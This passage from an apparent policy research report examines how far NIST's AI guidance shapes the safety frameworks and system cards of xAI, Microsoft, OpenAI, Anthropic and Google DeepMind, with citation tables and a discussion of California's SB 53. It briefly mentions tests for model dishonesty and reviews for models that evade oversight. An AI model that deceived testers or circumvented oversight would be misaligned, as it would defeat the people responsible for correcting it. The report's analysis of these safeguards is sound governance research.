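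*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges grew more willing to infer from the mere existence of anti-harassment policies and similar structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power, or when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

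AI law could develop in a similar way, with developers' practices shaping NIST's guidance and the law then treating compliance with that guidance as proof of care. Colorado took a step in this direction when its original AI Act recognised the AI RMF as a basis for a legal defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), though the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The parallel with employment law is loose, because AI law has nothing comparable to the more than three decades of rulings that Edelman and colleagues studied. But any such provision gives companies a reason to document conformity with NIST guidance whether or not they change their methods.

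### What happened with NIST's earlier voluntary framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from 2014, has a longer record than its AI guidance, and that record shows how hard adoption is to measure. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, covered 16 sectors, including water, energy and banking. Federal agencies had determined how far organisations used the framework in three sectors, taken first steps to do so in four, and not started in the other nine. For 11 of the 16 sectors, the lead agencies could not identify any improvement from the framework.

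The report's best figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that 146 water utilities had increased their use of the framework's recommended controls by about 32%. This is evidence of changed practice because it measures the use of the controls, not what the utilities wrote about them. But all 146 had requested and received a technical assessment. They were probably more motivated than most utilities, and the assessment may have contributed as much to the increase as the framework did.

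Citations of the same framework are far easier to find. For *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues read the 2024 annual reports of 97 of the largest US companies. Fifty-one companies named the framework, although the disclosure rule didn't require it. They used phrases such as "informed by", "aligns with" and "based on", which commit a company to different things and mostly to very little. Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, reviewed more than 2,000 annual reports and found the framework in 29% of them. It suggested that companies cite such frameworks "likely as a proxy for showing due care".

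The evidence for the AI RMF is mostly self-reported. In a survey by AuditBoard, another compliance software company, 49% of organisations said they were aligning with it. AuditBoard described the framework as "both a risk shield and a reputational asset" for many of them. The figure measures how many organisations claim to be aligning, so it ranks near the bottom of the scale of citations.

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had a language model play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person running an AI system. In each role, the model applied the AI RMF to three difficult situations for each of two kinds of lending software. They ran each combination five times, and a language model then scored the 120 responses.

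All 120 responses turned the framework into activities suited to the role. Only 57 got full marks for governance value, meaning the activity would help the organisation notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes, and 22 got full marks for plausibly reducing risk. All 30 responses from the simulated executives got full marks for governance value, compared with 3 of the 30 from the system owners. The researchers attributed this difference to the executives' authority to act.

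The experiment shows that descriptions of AI RMF activities are easy to produce. If a model can describe suitable activities every time, a fluent account of them in a company report is little evidence that anyone changed anything. The numbers don't estimate what real companies do, and Simons and Broniatowski did not intend them to. Both the employees and the judge were software, and the difference between roles partly reflects the authority that each role carries.

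### Influence without a citation

Counting citations can also understate NIST's influence. A tester who served on a NIST task force might apply a recommendation at work without citing it. Government staff who test a model together with its developer might suggest a better control group in conversation. A developer might follow a law or an international standard whose drafters took the idea from NIST, and cite only that law or standard. The developer's stated reason for the change would then be accurate but incomplete, and a reader would have to trace where the wording of the law or standard came from to find NIST's influence.

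Developers may also have good reasons to leave NIST out. A company may prefer not to tie its policy to a draft that NIST could change. Precise claims carry legal risk too. Handler and colleagues point to the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds, a software company that had claimed to follow the Cybersecurity Framework. The regulator alleged that internal assessments showed the company met few of NIST's controls. A cautious lawyer might replace "follows" with "informed by", or delete the reference, even where the practice is real. Vague wording is therefore poor evidence that the practice is missing.

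A reader can also use the tests for date, specificity and earlier versions to look for influence that isn't cited. Handler and colleagues found a possible case in the same annual reports. About 3% of the companies limited their statements about the effects of cyber incidents to the past three years. The disclosure rule doesn't mention that period, but a firm that rates companies for shareholders asks about the same three years. The companies may have been answering the rating firm without naming it.

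A match between a developer's methods and a distinctive NIST recommendation would suggest that NIST influenced those methods, particularly if several developers adopted the recommendation soon after publication. Joint testing makes such a match harder to interpret, because government staff also learn from developers. If a developer and NIST describe the same unusual test a few months after working together, the publication dates may not show who had the idea first.

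## Which NIST documents do developers' safety frameworks cite?

Three of five recent safety frameworks from leading developers cite the AI RMF, and two of these also cite NIST's security standards. None of the five cites AI 600-1 or either draft of AI 800-1. All three cite the AI RMF only in general terms, whereas the same developers cite some other sources, mainly a report on model security and an EU code of practice, for particular thresholds and decisions.

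### The developers with safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published a safety framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR, an evaluator that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, recorded which of nine common elements each framework contains. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and seven commit the developer to eliciting a model's full capabilities in tests. The frameworks therefore address many of the same topics as the AI 800-1 drafts on misuse, whether or not they cite them.

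Most of the twelve focus on severe harms. By METR's summary, Meta covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and G42 covers biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Amazon covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Magic adds models that replicate on their own, and Naver covers loss of control and misuse. Cohere and NVIDIA cover a wider range of risks and come closest to the Profile, whose 12 risks include abusive content and harmful bias. Cohere's list includes child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and NVIDIA's includes manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

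Four of the developers on METR's list have since published new versions of their frameworks, all in 2026: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* in February, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) in June and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July. OpenAI has also added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to the Preparedness Framework that METR listed. The census below covers these five documents but not the Preparedness Framework or the other seven developers' frameworks, so it can't show whether those cite NIST.

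### Six mentions of NIST in five frameworks

The search terms were "NIST", "600-1", "800-1", "Generative AI Profile", "Risk Management Framework" and "CAISI". "800-1" also matches SP 800-171, and "Risk Management Framework" matches a section heading that xAI uses for its own process. Excluding these false matches, the five documents contain six mentions of NIST publications, three of the AI RMF and three of security standards.

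| Developer | Version | NIST documents named | Place in the text | Grade of citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2026 | SP 800-53, SP 800-218 | Security measures | General claim of alignment |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | AI RMF | Closing section on collaboration | General claim, with some borrowed vocabulary |
| OpenAI | No date in the text | AI RMF | Introduction | General claim of alignment |
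| xAI | 30 June 2026 | AI RMF | Introduction | General claim of alignment |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | SP 800-171, Revision 3 | Security mitigations | General claim, with an exact edition |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | None | – | – |
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | None | – | – |

CAISI doesn't appear in any of the five either. OpenAI comes closest to naming it by listing "the U.S. government" among the bodies whose feedback it may use when identifying risks.

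The two blanks in the table mean different things. The missing citation in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is weak evidence about the company as a whole, because Anthropic limits that policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and deals with further legal requirements in separate documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses for California's SB 53. According to the Governor of California (2025), that law requires large developers to describe how they have incorporated national and international standards. If Anthropic cites NIST in its safety policies, the citation is therefore more likely to be in the compliance framework.

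Google DeepMind's omission of NIST is more informative, because its framework names the work that informed it. A footnote lists a UK government guide to emerging safety processes, METR's work, policies from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports, but nothing from NIST. The company may still use NIST guidance elsewhere.

### What the developers say about the AI RMF

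Microsoft writes that it "leverages" the AI RMF when it develops and deploys new generative AI systems and models, and names the AI RMF's four functions. The Profile would have been a more exact citation for generative AI. Earlier in its own framework, Microsoft describes its general approach as "mapping, measuring, and mitigating risks", which is close to NIST's map, measure and manage. It refers readers to its responsible AI transparency report for more detail on how it uses the AI RMF.

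OpenAI mentions the AI RMF once in its safety framework. It describes its approach as "informed by" emerging standards, such as the AI RMF, frontier safety laws and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It doesn't connect the AI RMF to any of the tests, risk tiers or safeguards in the rest of the document.

xAI, which also pairs the AI RMF with ISO 42001, makes the broadest claim. It says it evaluates both during annual reviews and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards, but it doesn't name a benchmark or safeguard that resulted. It's also unclear how a developer would integrate the AI RMF into a benchmark, since the framework's subcategories describe outcomes for an organisation and contain no test questions or pass marks.

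### Are the security citations more specific?

Microsoft's framework names NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-218 as examples of best practice that the company will apply "as relevant and appropriate". It then lists measures for high-risk models, such as encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them, and hiring outsiders to simulate a theft. It doesn't match any of these measures to a NIST control, although SP 800-53 gives every control a code, such as AC-6 for the rule that people get only the access they need.

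xAI has the most exact of the six citations. It says it adopted its information security standards on the basis of SP 800-171, Revision 3, and that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support them. (In a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.) With the edition named, an auditor could take the standard's requirements one by one and ask whether xAI meets them. Nobody could do that with OpenAI's sentence on the AI RMF. But NIST wrote SP 800-171 for sensitive government information, so a company that wants government work has a reason to adopt it whatever it thinks about frontier risks.

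OpenAI does not fit this pattern, because its security section cites four ISO standards and SOC 2 audits but no NIST standard. The contrast between exact security citations and vague AI citations is therefore based on only two companies, and even they cite whole security documents.

For a citation tied to particular decisions, the better example is Google DeepMind's use of a report by RAND, a research organisation. RAND ranks security for model weights by how capable an attacker it should stop. Google DeepMind recommends a RAND level for each of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards:

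| Critical capability | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help with CBRN threats, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | 2+ (level 2, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups) |
| The model has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 |
| The model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind gives its reasons for each level and cites page numbers in RAND's report. It says it adopts the goals of each level but not the concrete measures. Anthropic cites RAND's level 4 as roughly what developers would need at two of its thresholds, but it presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it alone.

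NIST drew on the same RAND report, but developers that cite RAND directly can use its numbered security levels. These are easier to tie to a threshold than NIST's advice to match security to the threat.

Developers' frameworks also cite the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more precisely than they cite the AI RMF. The code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models. It can leave a report unchanged if, for example, the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2 of the code. xAI credits the code in a footnote to the analysis that produced its four risk domains: CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

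OpenAI's wording also follows the code where it doesn't cite it. Measure 4.1 of the code, as METR quotes it, calls for measurable risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities, which may also use "risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics". OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds that incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics". This match is expected because the framework is also OpenAI's public summary for the EU code. Still, it shows that a document that shaped a framework can affect its detailed wording, and OpenAI's text has no comparable similarities to the AI RMF.

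### Do the frameworks follow the misuse drafts without citing them?

How developers define marginal risk could show NIST's influence even where they don't cite it. NIST's baseline for marginal risk includes other AI models already available to attackers, but most of the five developers chose a different baseline for at least some of their thresholds.

| Developer | What it compares a model's help with |
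|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 (for novices making known chemical or biological threats) |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI (for misuse) |
| Anthropic | For example, the best AI models as of 2023 (for novel chemical or biological weapons) |
| xAI | No stated baseline |

The choice of baseline can decide how much added risk an evaluation finds. A new model that only matches a rival's recent one adds almost no risk over NIST's baseline. OpenAI's 2021 baseline includes neither model, so all of the new model's help counts. OpenAI's threshold therefore avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with each release.

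Google DeepMind would also count all of the help when it decides whether the model has reached a critical capability level. But it may then consider the rival's model when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which restores much of NIST's approach. Anthropic also allows arguments from marginal risk, but if one plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

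Three developers have thresholds that NIST's draft doesn't explain. Microsoft is closer to NIST. It considers marginal uplift over current tools and, much as NIST recommends, wants testers to extrapolate from their own elicitation effort to the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft doesn't credit NIST for either practice, though, and could have taken the idea of marginal risk from industry groups such as SIIA.

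### Why cite the AI RMF and leave out the rest?

None of the five developers explains why it left out the Profile and the misuse drafts, so the reasons have to be inferred.

Draft status could explain why the frameworks don't cite the misuse drafts, but it can't explain why they don't cite the Profile, which is final. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares five developers' frameworks with risk management standards, describes international standards as documents developed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. ISO 42001 fits that description, unlike the misuse drafts. But developers also cite informal work. OpenAI draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, and Google DeepMind lists its competitors' policies.

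The Profile may be too broad, since most of its 12 risks fall outside frameworks about mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. However, the AI RMF is broader still, and three developers cite it. Breadth may even help a document get cited, because a company can say that a very general framework informs its work without committing to anything specific. Cohere and NVIDIA would be a useful test. Their frameworks cover more of the Profile's subjects, so if breadth deters other developers, these two have the least reason to leave the Profile out.

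A third possibility is that developers prefer standards they can be certified against. In *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic says that accredited certifications, such as ISO 42001, provide "independent validation" of its risk frameworks. NIST issues no certificate for the AI RMF, the Profile or the misuse drafts. A preference for certification would explain why ISO 42001 appears beside the AI RMF in all three frameworks that cite it, but not why the AI RMF appears there. RAND's levels have no certificate either, yet Google DeepMind built its security recommendations around them. Anthropic holds the ISO certificate but doesn't mention it in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

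Alternatives to the NIST drafts probably explain more. The EU code covers much of what the misuse drafts cover, including risk tiers, model evaluations and reporting, and developers that sell in Europe have a legal reason to follow it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, also draws mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on existing frameworks and SB 53, though METR is not under the same legal pressure. A company that has organised its framework around the code would gain little by citing an American draft on the same subjects.

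An article in the National Law Review advises companies to align their SB 53 frameworks with established standards "such as NIST AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC 42001". Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all cite ISO/IEC 42001, but none of them cites AI 600-1, the Profile. They may see the AI RMF as enough, because it is NIST's best-known AI document, is easy to mention in a single clause, and already shows regulators and customers that the developer has cited a national framework.

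## Did methods change when NIST citations entered the frameworks?

The AI RMF citations in the current frameworks of xAI, Microsoft and OpenAI date from December 2025 to June 2026, around the time a California law began to require large developers to explain how they use standards. xAI did not change its published tests or limits when it added its citation. Microsoft changed several procedures in the version that added the AI RMF, but it attributes the revision to new laws and the EU code. OpenAI presents its new framework as a record of what it already does. The clearest sign that NIST influenced a particular safeguard is a line in xAI's 2025 frameworks thanking NIST's experts. That line cites no NIST document, and xAI has since removed it.

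### What SB 53 requires on standards

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, the first of which is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.

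The section doesn't name NIST or specify how detailed the description must be, so one sentence may be enough. In its example framework, METR addresses the clause by writing that the framework aims to meet or exceed the EU code and SB 53, and quotes the clause in a footnote.

Legislators added the standards clause late. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill in July, it listed no duty concerning standards. The bill would then have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. By the committee's September analysis, legislators had added the standards clause and removed both the call for specific detail and the item on reproducibility. NIST's second misuse draft also recommends that developers describe capability tests in enough detail to reproduce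 them. The legislature therefore dropped a requirement close to this recommendation and added one that a company can probably meet by naming a standard.

All three developers that cite the AI RMF do so in a passage that covers each part of the clause:

| Part of the clause | xAI, December 2025 | Microsoft, February 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards | AI RMF | AI RMF | AI RMF |
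| International standards | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
| Industry best practices | Frontier Model Forum | Frontier Model Forum | METR's proposal for scaling policies, and "industry best practices" |

Microsoft introduces its list in nearly the same words as the statute, promising to show how it aligns with "relevant international, national, or industry consensus best practices and standards".

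The law also explains the timing. Microsoft and xAI released frameworks in 2025 that didn't mention the AI RMF, although it was already at least two years old. For a developer that needed to name a national standard in early 2026, the AI RMF was an obvious choice.

### xAI added the citation and kept its tests

The comparison is easiest for xAI, because it published numerical limits. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, doesn't cite NIST's similarly named framework. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced the August document on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and opens with a statement that it complies with the law.

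In both versions, xAI names four public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. The Virology Capabilities Test tests knowledge of practical laboratory work with viruses. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In BioLP-bench, a model must find a mistake researchers planted in a laboratory protocol. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level hacking challenges.

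The two limits for releasing a model are also the same. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal question set built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its dishonesty rate must be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
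|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Not cited | Cited | Cited |
| NIST security standard | None | None | SP 800-171, Revision 3 |
| Named tests of dangerous capabilities | Four | The same four | None |
| Limit on restricted queries answered | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No number |
| Limit on dishonesty (MASK) | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No number |
| Steps that the biology and chemistry filters block | Listed, with credit to NIST | Listed, with credit to NIST | Not listed, no credit |

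In December xAI gave one example of how it integrates such standards into its benchmarks: "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus". This is the only place where any of the three developers connects its list of standards to a named test. But xAI was already using WMDP in August, and it describes the benchmark in the same words in both versions without saying what it aligned.

The December framework does contain new procedures, and SB 53 has an item for each of them:

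| What xAI added in December 2025 | Matching subject in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A review of test results and mitigations before deployment | Reviewing both as part of the decision to deploy |
| A review of risks such as oversight evasion before wide internal use | Catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight |
| Updates before major new capabilities and after incidents | Criteria that trigger updates |
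| Encryption of weights, access controls and monitoring | Security of unreleased weights |
| Ways of spotting critical incidents | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents |
| Periodic audits by the people responsible for each risk | Internal governance to ensure implementation |

xAI also replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with the law's, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

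SB 53 is a simpler explanation for these additions as a whole than the AI RMF, though some would fit both. Audits and clear responsibility for risks belong to the AI RMF's Govern function, and incident response belongs to its Manage function. But the AI RMF was already available in August, and the item on internal use is much closer to SB 53's wording than to the AI RMF's more general guidance.

### What xAI removed in June 2026

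xAI's June 2026 framework keeps the sentence on the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 but drops the Frontier Model Forum and the WMDP example. The four named tests are gone, along with MASK and both limits. xAI now writes that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for CBRN risks, and refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out. In both 2025 versions it had said it planned to add more thresholds.

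xAI may still run the same tests against the same limits, and a company can have reasons for keeping them out of a policy it must update formally. But an outsider who wants to know whether the AI RMF affects xAI's testing has less to go on than in December. The citation outlasted the only tests a reader could have compared it with.

xAI also broadened the June framework by promising a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and listing human uplift studies among the methods it may use. This version alone doesn't show that xAI took the uplift studies from NIST, although NIST's second misuse draft recommends them. The surrounding vocabulary seems to come from the EU code, which xAI credits in two footnotes. Phrases such as "model-independent information" and "making available on the market" also appear in METR's example framework, which draws mainly on that code.

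Removals like these are hard for outsiders to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time "without clear justification". SB 53 should make such cases easier to judge, because a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The June framework has no change log, so any explanation would have to be in a separate document.

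xAI's new security citation deserves more credit than its AI RMF sentence, because the words "based on" amount to a claim that SP 800-171 came first. xAI then names three protections: encrypted weights, access controls based on people's roles, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfer. All three had appeared in the December framework in the same words, with no standard attached.

That could be retroactive mapping, or xAI could have been working towards the standard before naming it. The SOC 2 Type II evaluations xAI mentions cover a period of time, so at least some of its controls had probably been running for months. The June version also adds regular access reviews and a rule that people get only the access they need. SP 800-171 requires both, but so do most security standards. A list of the requirements xAI newly met, with dates, would show whether the standard changed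 its security.

### NIST's uncited help with xAI's filters

In its two 2025 frameworks, xAI describes filters that screen conversations for certain biology and chemistry topics and return a brief refusal. To decide what the filters should block, xAI says it worked "in close collaboration" with experts at SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology, to identify the critical steps in developing a weapon. These include planning, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, and carrying out particular laboratory methods.

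This is much better evidence of influence than the AI RMF sentence, because it ties NIST's people to a specific safeguard. A filter also takes resources to build and run, and it will sometimes refuse a legitimate researcher. Yet a count of NIST citations would show none in August and one in December, although the safeguard and the help behind it were the same in both.

It's less clear that a NIST document influenced xAI's method. The method resembles the threat profiles in the misuse drafts, which break a harm down into a chain of tasks and identify where a model would help. But xAI cites work by Nelson and Rose for the stages of designing a bioweapon, and that work dates from 2023, before either draft. xAI doesn't say which part of NIST it worked with, what the NIST experts contributed, or when. It also credits three other organisations, any of which could have suggested the approach.

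In June 2026 xAI kept the filters and the general strategy of blocking critical steps, but removed the list of steps and the names of all four organisations. There is a good reason to remove the list, because attackers could use it to learn what the filters detect, but that wouldn't explain removing the names. xAI's current framework retains a general statement about the AI RMF but no longer mentions the one NIST contribution that a reader could connect to a safeguard.

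### Microsoft changed procedures and credited the law

Microsoft's February 2025 framework cited two NIST security standards, SP 800-53 and SP 800-218, but no NIST guidance on AI. It already described mapping, measuring and mitigating risks, wording that resembles the AI RMF's functions. Microsoft had also pledged in 2023 to implement the AI RMF, so its citation of NIST's AI guidance in February 2026 probably reflects an existing practice.

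Unlike xAI, Microsoft publishes a change log. In the February 2026 entry, Microsoft describes the revision as a one-year update that followed the completion of the EU code, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. Microsoft doesn't mention NIST in the entry. The addition of the AI RMF presumably falls under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

Several procedures changed between the two versions:

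- Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months. It now does so at least every twelve, which matches the yearly review in SB 53.
- It used to repeat its in-depth capability assessments at least every six months. It now repeats them when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially.
- It used to publish updates when they took effect "where appropriate". It now publishes material revisions within 30 days, the limit in SB 53.
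- It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks.
- It added an early screening test after post-training, the stage at which a developer refines a model's behaviour.

Two of these changes make reviews less frequent. The change log attributes the second to "emerging industry standards" without naming any. METR's example framework similarly triggers a full assessment when a model changes materially, but it also keeps a six-month interval for the most capable models. NIST's misuse drafts call for repeated testing but don't set an interval, so they can't explain the change in schedule.

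The change most likely to reflect NIST's influence is Microsoft's new passage on risk modelling. For each capability it tracks, Microsoft now works out scenarios, threat actors, ways an AI model could raise or lower the risk, technical bottlenecks, and the likelihood and severity of the result. A NIST threat profile contains nearly the same elements. Microsoft uses these risk models to choose its red-team exercises and evaluations.

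The EU code still explains the passage better, and the change log names the code. Microsoft writes of "risk modeling" and never of threat profiles, and OpenAI and xAI both use a similar term, "systemic risk modelling", in frameworks that follow the code. Microsoft's risk models are also meant to cover every capability it tracks, including loss of control, whereas the misuse drafts cover only deliberate misuse.

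NIST could still have contributed to the details. The code could have prompted Microsoft to write the passage, and Microsoft could have drawn on the misuse draft for the list of elements. But ideas like threat actors and bottlenecks were widely used by then. xAI, for example, was writing about bottlenecks in August 2025. The passage contains none of the more unusual requests in the misuse drafts, such as a written forecast of a model's capabilities before training, or a comparison of past predictions with what happened.

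Another similarity predates the citation. Microsoft's first framework moved from tests that need few resources to tests that need more, as NIST's second misuse draft suggests. It used general benchmarks as an early warning and reserved deeper assessment for models that did well on them. The framework appeared weeks after the second draft, which left little time for a large company to redesign its process. Microsoft traces the framework to the safety commitments it made in Seoul in May 2024, two months before NIST published its first draft.

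### OpenAI and Anthropic wrote compliance frameworks beside older policies

OpenAI and Anthropic each kept an existing safety policy and published a second document to comply with the law. Because the second document has no earlier version, it has to be compared with the older policy to see whether methods changed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to 15 April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new framework applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. In the new framework, OpenAI says one purpose is "to document our current technical and organizational processes".

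The risk tiers support that description. For biological and chemical threats, the second and third tiers repeat almost word for word the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the April 2025 policy, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. The thresholds that follow OpenAI's sentence about being informed by the AI RMF are therefore ones it had published more than a year earlier.

The same is true of who makes the decisions. In the new framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform the company's written case for why a model's risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) had already described the group as an internal body that reviews threat models and reports on capabilities and safeguards, and advises OpenAI's leadership on which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the older policy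 for more detail on how it governs deployment.

The new material in OpenAI's document mostly concerns harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, a risk the Preparedness Framework already covered.

Anthropic's descriptions of its two documents allow a coarser comparison. When it announced the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, Anthropic wrote that much of the framework reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards. Anthropic dates the first version of that policy to September 2023, ten months before NIST published the Profile and the first misuse draft. The announcement doesn't name any NIST document.

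The two documents don't cover the same risks. According to Anthropic (2026), the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also assesses cyber offence and radiological and nuclear threats, all of which fall within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. By July 2026 Anthropic said the framework also covered harmful manipulation, which the December announcement hadn't mentioned. Anthropic may have revised the framework in between or only described it more fully.

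If it was a revision, Anthropic made the same change as the other developers. All four now list harmful manipulation and loss of control alongside CBRN and cyber risks, and these are the four main risks in the EU code. NIST's guidance is a poor explanation for this, because neither the misuse drafts nor the Profile covers loss of control. The Profile's entry on information integrity overlaps with manipulation, but Microsoft credits the code, and xAI uses the code's term with a footnote.

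### What a general reference may summarise

Developers can fairly object that a public framework is a poor guide to whether their methods changed, because one sentence in it could summarise years of training, record-keeping and internal review. OpenAI describes its document as the "publicly available summary" of the safety framework it keeps under the EU code, so a fuller version exists. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. Microsoft runs its frontier framework inside a larger AI governance programme, which may be where most of its work with the AI RMF happens.

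The objection is stronger for the AI RMF than it would be for the misuse drafts. The AI RMF is mainly about how an organisation makes decisions, so it might change who has to approve a release or how staff record a risk without changing the benchmarks. xAI's unchanged limits are good evidence that the AI RMF didn't alter those limits, but weak evidence about its effect on the rest of the company. Governance is also the area where developers have the most to borrow. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the industry's best commitments, taken together, would earn 75% of the possible score for risk governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. One explanation it offers is that governance can draw on precedents from other industries.

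Developers may also influence NIST's guidance. Anthropic says it works with NIST to strengthen the AI RMF and contributes findings from its safety research to the accompanying playbook. If a later Anthropic practice matched the playbook, the company might have been following guidance it had contributed itself.

SB 53 gives these general statements some legal weight. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks, and the committee's September analysis puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million. If xAI never evaluated the AI RMF in an annual review, its claim to do so could violate this rule. This makes developers less likely to invent such claims. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it would be hard to prove that OpenAI's approach was not "informed by" a document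 its staff had read.

Developers could answer much of this question without revealing anything sensitive. If the AI RMF led Microsoft to add a sign-off or an audit, for example, Microsoft could list the relevant subcategory and the date in its change log. This would not help an attacker, and Microsoft already uses the log to credit the EU code and two state laws.

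## What do system cards and company transparency reports cite?

System cards describe tests a developer has run on a particular model, so they can show a change in method more directly than a safety framework can. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, a model card from March 2024, credits the AI RMF. Four months before the Profile and the first misuse draft came out, it already contained much of what NIST later recommended for biological testing. Microsoft has described its AI work in the AI RMF's terms since 2023. Many of the practices it describes this way are older than the AI RMF, and it gives other reasons for most of the newer practices.

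### Which policies the 2026 cards follow

Anthropic and OpenAI organise their tests for severe risks around their own policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, names the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework as the basis for its risk tests. Its thresholds for chemical and biological risks are CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate headings for tests of "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities, the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

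A card's headings and summary show which policy it follows, but only the full text can confirm that it never cites NIST. The Claude 3 card, for example, refers to the AI RMF in one sentence of a section on release decisions. Cards from two developers are also weak evidence of what Google, xAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA or IBM cite in theirs.

A mention of NIST can refer to CAISI's role as a tester rather than to a NIST document that the company follows. In a Claude card published after the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, Anthropic includes the heading "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI" among its biological results. (ASL-4 is one of the numbered AI Safety Levels that Anthropic used to rank risk.) The heading is evidence that CAISI took part in attacks on the model, but not that anyone used AI 800-1 to plan them. Developers credit other testers in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6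 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and Anthropic credits METR in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Other mentions concern only security. Microsoft (2023) wrote in its July 2023 voluntary commitments that it had mapped its secure software development process to SP 800-218.

### The AI RMF in the Claude 3 card

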